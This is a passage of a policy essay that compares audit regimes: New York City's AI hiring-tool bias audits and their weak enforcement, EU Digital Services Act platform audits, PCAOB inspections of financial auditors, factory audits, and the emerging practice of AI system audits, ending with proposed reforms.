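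Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. The law defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so it can never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) traces such problems to the city's rules, which let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let auditors omit some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose this. An accountant working under ISAE 3000 would have to judge whether such criteria were complete and neutral before accepting the job.

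Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that an audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

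### How the city enforced its law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for detecting such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called its system "ineffective".

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the most telling comparison. The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their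 firm, DCI, carries out Local Law 144 audits itself.)

The 17 violations were only potential ones, and the department didn't agree to investigate them all fully. If all 17 were real, the department had missed about 94% of them. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it may have missed faults it had the means to find.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers with posted audits, which Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The department therefore checked companies that had at least tried to comply, and couldn't catch employers that had posted nothing.

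The department relied on complaints to find those cases. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a perfect hotline would have helped only candidates who knew that software had been used to assess them, and employers that ignore the law don't tell candidates about the software.

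Wright and colleagues read the law as not allowing the department to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's Office concluded that the department could do so but rarely did. The department says it has limited resources and sees no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Few complaints and one confirmed problem are weak evidence that non-compliance isn't widespread, because the department would also see few problems if it couldn't detect violations.

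The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It will route complaints properly, use technical experts and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

### Audits of the largest online platforms

The DSA is clearer about who needs an audit. The European Commission designates each service that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and publishes the list. Of the 25 services that had to be audited in 2025, 23 had published an audit report by December, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Because the list is public, anyone could see that the other two, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not.

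Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act must give reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use. For each obligation, the auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Google explains in its response to its second audit that if the opinion is not simply "positive", the auditor should recommend specific improvements and, where applicable, a timeframe. The platform must then publish a reply.

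| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

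More than four in five platforms got the same overall opinion, so it is of little use for comparing them. The opinions on single obligations are more informative. In the second round, auditors gave Snapchat no negative opinions, while Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions of any service, up from none the year before. Part of Wikipedia's increase may come from the counting method, because its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article.

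KPMG considers the fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% a steady improvement. KPMG audits several of these platforms, so it has an interest in the system looking successful, though the figures come from published reports. The percentages for individual obligations also appear to leave out cases where the auditor reached no conclusion. If so, a platform's record would look better if its auditor moved from a negative opinion to no conclusion.

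### Precise duties and vague ones

Some DSA obligations are easy to check. When somebody reports illegal content, a platform must promptly tell that person what it decided and how to contest the decision. An auditor can take a sample of reports and look for the replies. Articles 34 and 35 are much vaguer. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", such as risks to fundamental rights, public health and public debate, and take reasonable measures against them. The second round of audits produced these results:

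| Obligation | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people what happened to their reports (Article 16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment (Article 34.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Protect minors (Article 28.1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks (Article 35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

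Auditors failed nearly half of the platforms on answering complaints, a duty with a clear test. They rarely gave a negative opinion on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they gave fewer than a third of the platforms a fully positive one. The large share of positive opinions with comments suggests that auditors often had doubts but no agreed standard for when doubts justified a negative opinion, though platforms might also be better at assessing risks than at answering complaints.

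For *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) read all 19 reports from the first round of audits and found that auditors had mostly reduced the DSA's vague duties to procedural checks. They checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks and linked each risk to a countermeasure. They seldom judged how well the platform had assessed the risks.

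The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. To find a breach, an auditor has to decide which features are critical, but at least three auditors instead advised their clients to write clearer policies on when an assessment is necessary. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, criticises auditors' apparent reluctance to interpret the law and notes that some reports disclose compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. Similarly, an AI developer could set its own acceptable leak rate and then pass an audit against it.

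Criteria can become clearer once a law is in force. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines. In the third round, still incomplete on 1 December 2026, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

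### The auditor X replaced

FTI had also been the most critical auditor in the first round, when it audited the social network X and was the only auditor to give a negative opinion on Articles 34 and 35. It found that X hadn't properly analysed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but it never provided that assessment. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had treated this policy only as a safeguard, when it could also create risks.

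The Commission was already investigating X over the same duties. When that happens, most other auditors follow guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion on any obligation that the Commission is investigating. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok therefore received no conclusion on some of their systemic-risk duties. KPMG counted two services in that round whose auditors disclaimed even the overall opinion because of investigations.

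The group reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. An auditor who lacks evidence is right to disclaim a conclusion, but a regulator's investigation doesn't remove the evidence the auditor already has, and FTI evidently thought it had enough. Withholding conclusions in these cases also leaves the public without an independent opinion on the duties that the Commission suspects a platform of breaching.

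X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law requires. For the second round it hired BDO, which followed the group's guidance and gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. Albert sees this as a sign that companies can replace an inconvenient auditor. X may have had other reasons for switching, and EU rules on some other audits require companies to change auditors periodically. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

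In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Most services designated in 2024 published their first audits in 2025, so ChatGPT's could appear in 2027. Its auditor will have to assess compliance with the same vague duties, and ChatGPT's answers are harder to sample than replies to complaints.

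### What inspectors find when they check financial auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its staff select completed audits, read the auditor's working papers and publish their findings about each audit firm. They found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms the rate was 20%, down from 26%.

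A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor gave its opinion without having obtained enough appropriate evidence. The company's accounts may still be correct, just as an AI developer's assistant may rarely leak even if the developer never ran a proper test. Some companies whose audits had deficiencies do have to correct their accounts, but the deficiency rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

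The rate also doesn't apply to all audits, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones and concentrate on their most difficult parts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 audits are risky and half of those are deficient, compared with 10% of the other 900. An inspector who examines 80 risky audits and 20 others would expect to find deficiencies in 42 of the 100, although only 14% of all the audits are deficient. The rate could instead be too low, because an audit without a reported deficiency may have faults in a part that nobody inspected.

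Even with these qualifications, the rates are high for a profession with detailed standards, licensed practitioners and more than a century of experience. They are known only because someone reopened the audit files. The opinions would have looked normal, as EY's opinions on Wirecard did. For AI, the nearest equivalent to this checking of auditors' work is the accreditation of bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which covers audits of management systems but not tests of a model or reviews of a risk report.

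### Who the auditor is matters

Factory audits provide evidence about individual auditors. Many international brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for child labour, excessive working hours, blocked fire exits and other breaches of a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one large auditing company.

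Audit teams recorded fewer violations if they had less training or experience, if all their members were men, or if one of them had audited the factory before. They also recorded fewer when the factory, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, which fits the results from Gujarat.

Nobody re-inspected the factories, so we don't know how many violations each team missed, and a longer list isn't always more accurate. But the link with training suggests that the shorter lists were often incomplete, since training should help auditors notice more. The link with earlier visits is harder to interpret, because auditors might become friendly with managers or stop looking closely at a place they think they know, but a factory might also have fixed its problems after the first visit.

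All these teams worked for the same company, presumably under the same name and with nearly the same procedures. A well-known firm's name on a report is therefore an incomplete guide to the report's quality. A customer would learn more from the auditors' training and how often they had audited the same client.

The finding about earlier visits complicates the case for keeping an AI auditor long enough to learn how a developer works. One compromise would be to keep the firm but replace some of its team each year. A fixed rotation schedule would also prevent a company from presenting the dismissal of a critical auditor as routine.

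### AI audits without an established regime

Outside these laws, people who audit AI systems mostly invent their own methods. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* examined 58 documents about audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. It compared these audits with those in aerospace, where an external, independent auditor follows a recognised standard or certification scheme and tests whole systems for system-level faults.

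The 58 documents met the last condition because the reviewers had selected them for it, but they did badly on the other two. Nearly three quarters used an internal approach, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard or certification. The documents proposed more than 28 kinds of audit for 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust. One document covered 18 of these qualities, but the average was seven, so two companies could each publish an "AI audit" based on this literature without checking any of the same qualities.

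The reviewers ran their searches in November 2024 and mostly found academic work, so the sample leaves out recent commercial practice. It also consists mainly of proposals, which needn't be as complete as a working scheme. Still, this literature contains no accepted method for auditors to use.

Lack of access partly explains the preference for internal audits. Only about a quarter of the documents discuss the involvement of outside suppliers, although many AI systems depend on another company's model. The review contrasts this lack of access with the auditing of medical devices, where authorities that take part in an international audit programme get full access to the audited systems, even though the manufacturers also have trade secrets.

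Kim and colleagues have tried to supply the missing method. Their prototype sets out who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, what an assessor should ask each of them, how to rate the answers and documents against good practice, and how to write the report. It covers leaders, developers, end users and the people the system affects, while many earlier tools concentrate on technical staff.

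One study tried its method on two real systems, one that tags business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. It also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. The study reports early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and that it finds problems specific to each system.

The method has been tested more than most such proposals, but the researchers applied it themselves, so the trials can't show whether other people following the same instructions would reach the same ratings. Nobody knew beforehand what was wrong with either system, so the trials also can't show how many faults the method missed. The experts judged how useful the method seemed without having used it on a system of their own. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. A blind trial, in which several independent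 teams assess the same system with known faults, would show both how closely their ratings agree and how many faults the method misses.

### Where requirements break down

An audit requirement protects people only if four things happen: the system is audited, the auditor has relevant data and usable criteria, the auditor reports the violations, and somebody acts on the report. Suppose, using invented figures, that these happen in 90%, 80%, 85% and 50% of cases. The requirement then leads to action on about 31% of violations, the product of the four rates. If only 10% of systems are audited, the figure drops to 3.4%, and auditors who always reported violations would raise it only to 4%. The best reform therefore differs from one regime to another.

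The main weakness of New York's law is that employers decide whether it covers them, and nobody checks those who say it doesn't. An official list like the Commission's would help, but a city can't easily count hiring tools the way the Commission counts users. The city could instead require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it doesn't need one. Inspectors could then check these statements. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that the agency keep all audits in a public register, in a standard format, and that employers leave old versions online.

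Nearly every platform listed under the DSA is audited, but the difficulty is with the audit criteria. The companies in the White House accord could have the same problem, because they are to hire auditors before their minimum standards are due. Regulators can solve it without making every duty numerical. The guidelines on minors gave auditors something specific to compare a platform with, but still left room for argument about what is proportionate.

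Both the DSA and New York's law are weak at making companies act on audit findings. The DSA at least requires platforms to respond publicly to their auditors, which is how outsiders know that X rejected advice from its auditor, FTI. The European Commission can also fine platforms, but the case that led to its €120 million fine of X in December 2025, for breaching transparency rules, took two years. In New York, an employer can post a very poor impact ratio without having to explain it.

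The evidence is strongest for checking auditors' work, which was part of the package that worked in the Gujarat experiment. The evidence for clear criteria and official lists is weaker because it comes from comparing regimes that differ in many other ways, including the size and wealth of the companies they cover. For example, a large platform with a compliance department might publish its audit under almost any law.

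A company's power to replace its auditor is harder to deal with. Regulators could limit the benefit of switching without choosing auditors themselves. For example, they could require a new auditor to reach a conclusion on every point where the previous one gave a negative opinion, and to explain any disagreement. Under such a rule, BDO would have had to say whether X had fixed the faults FTI found.
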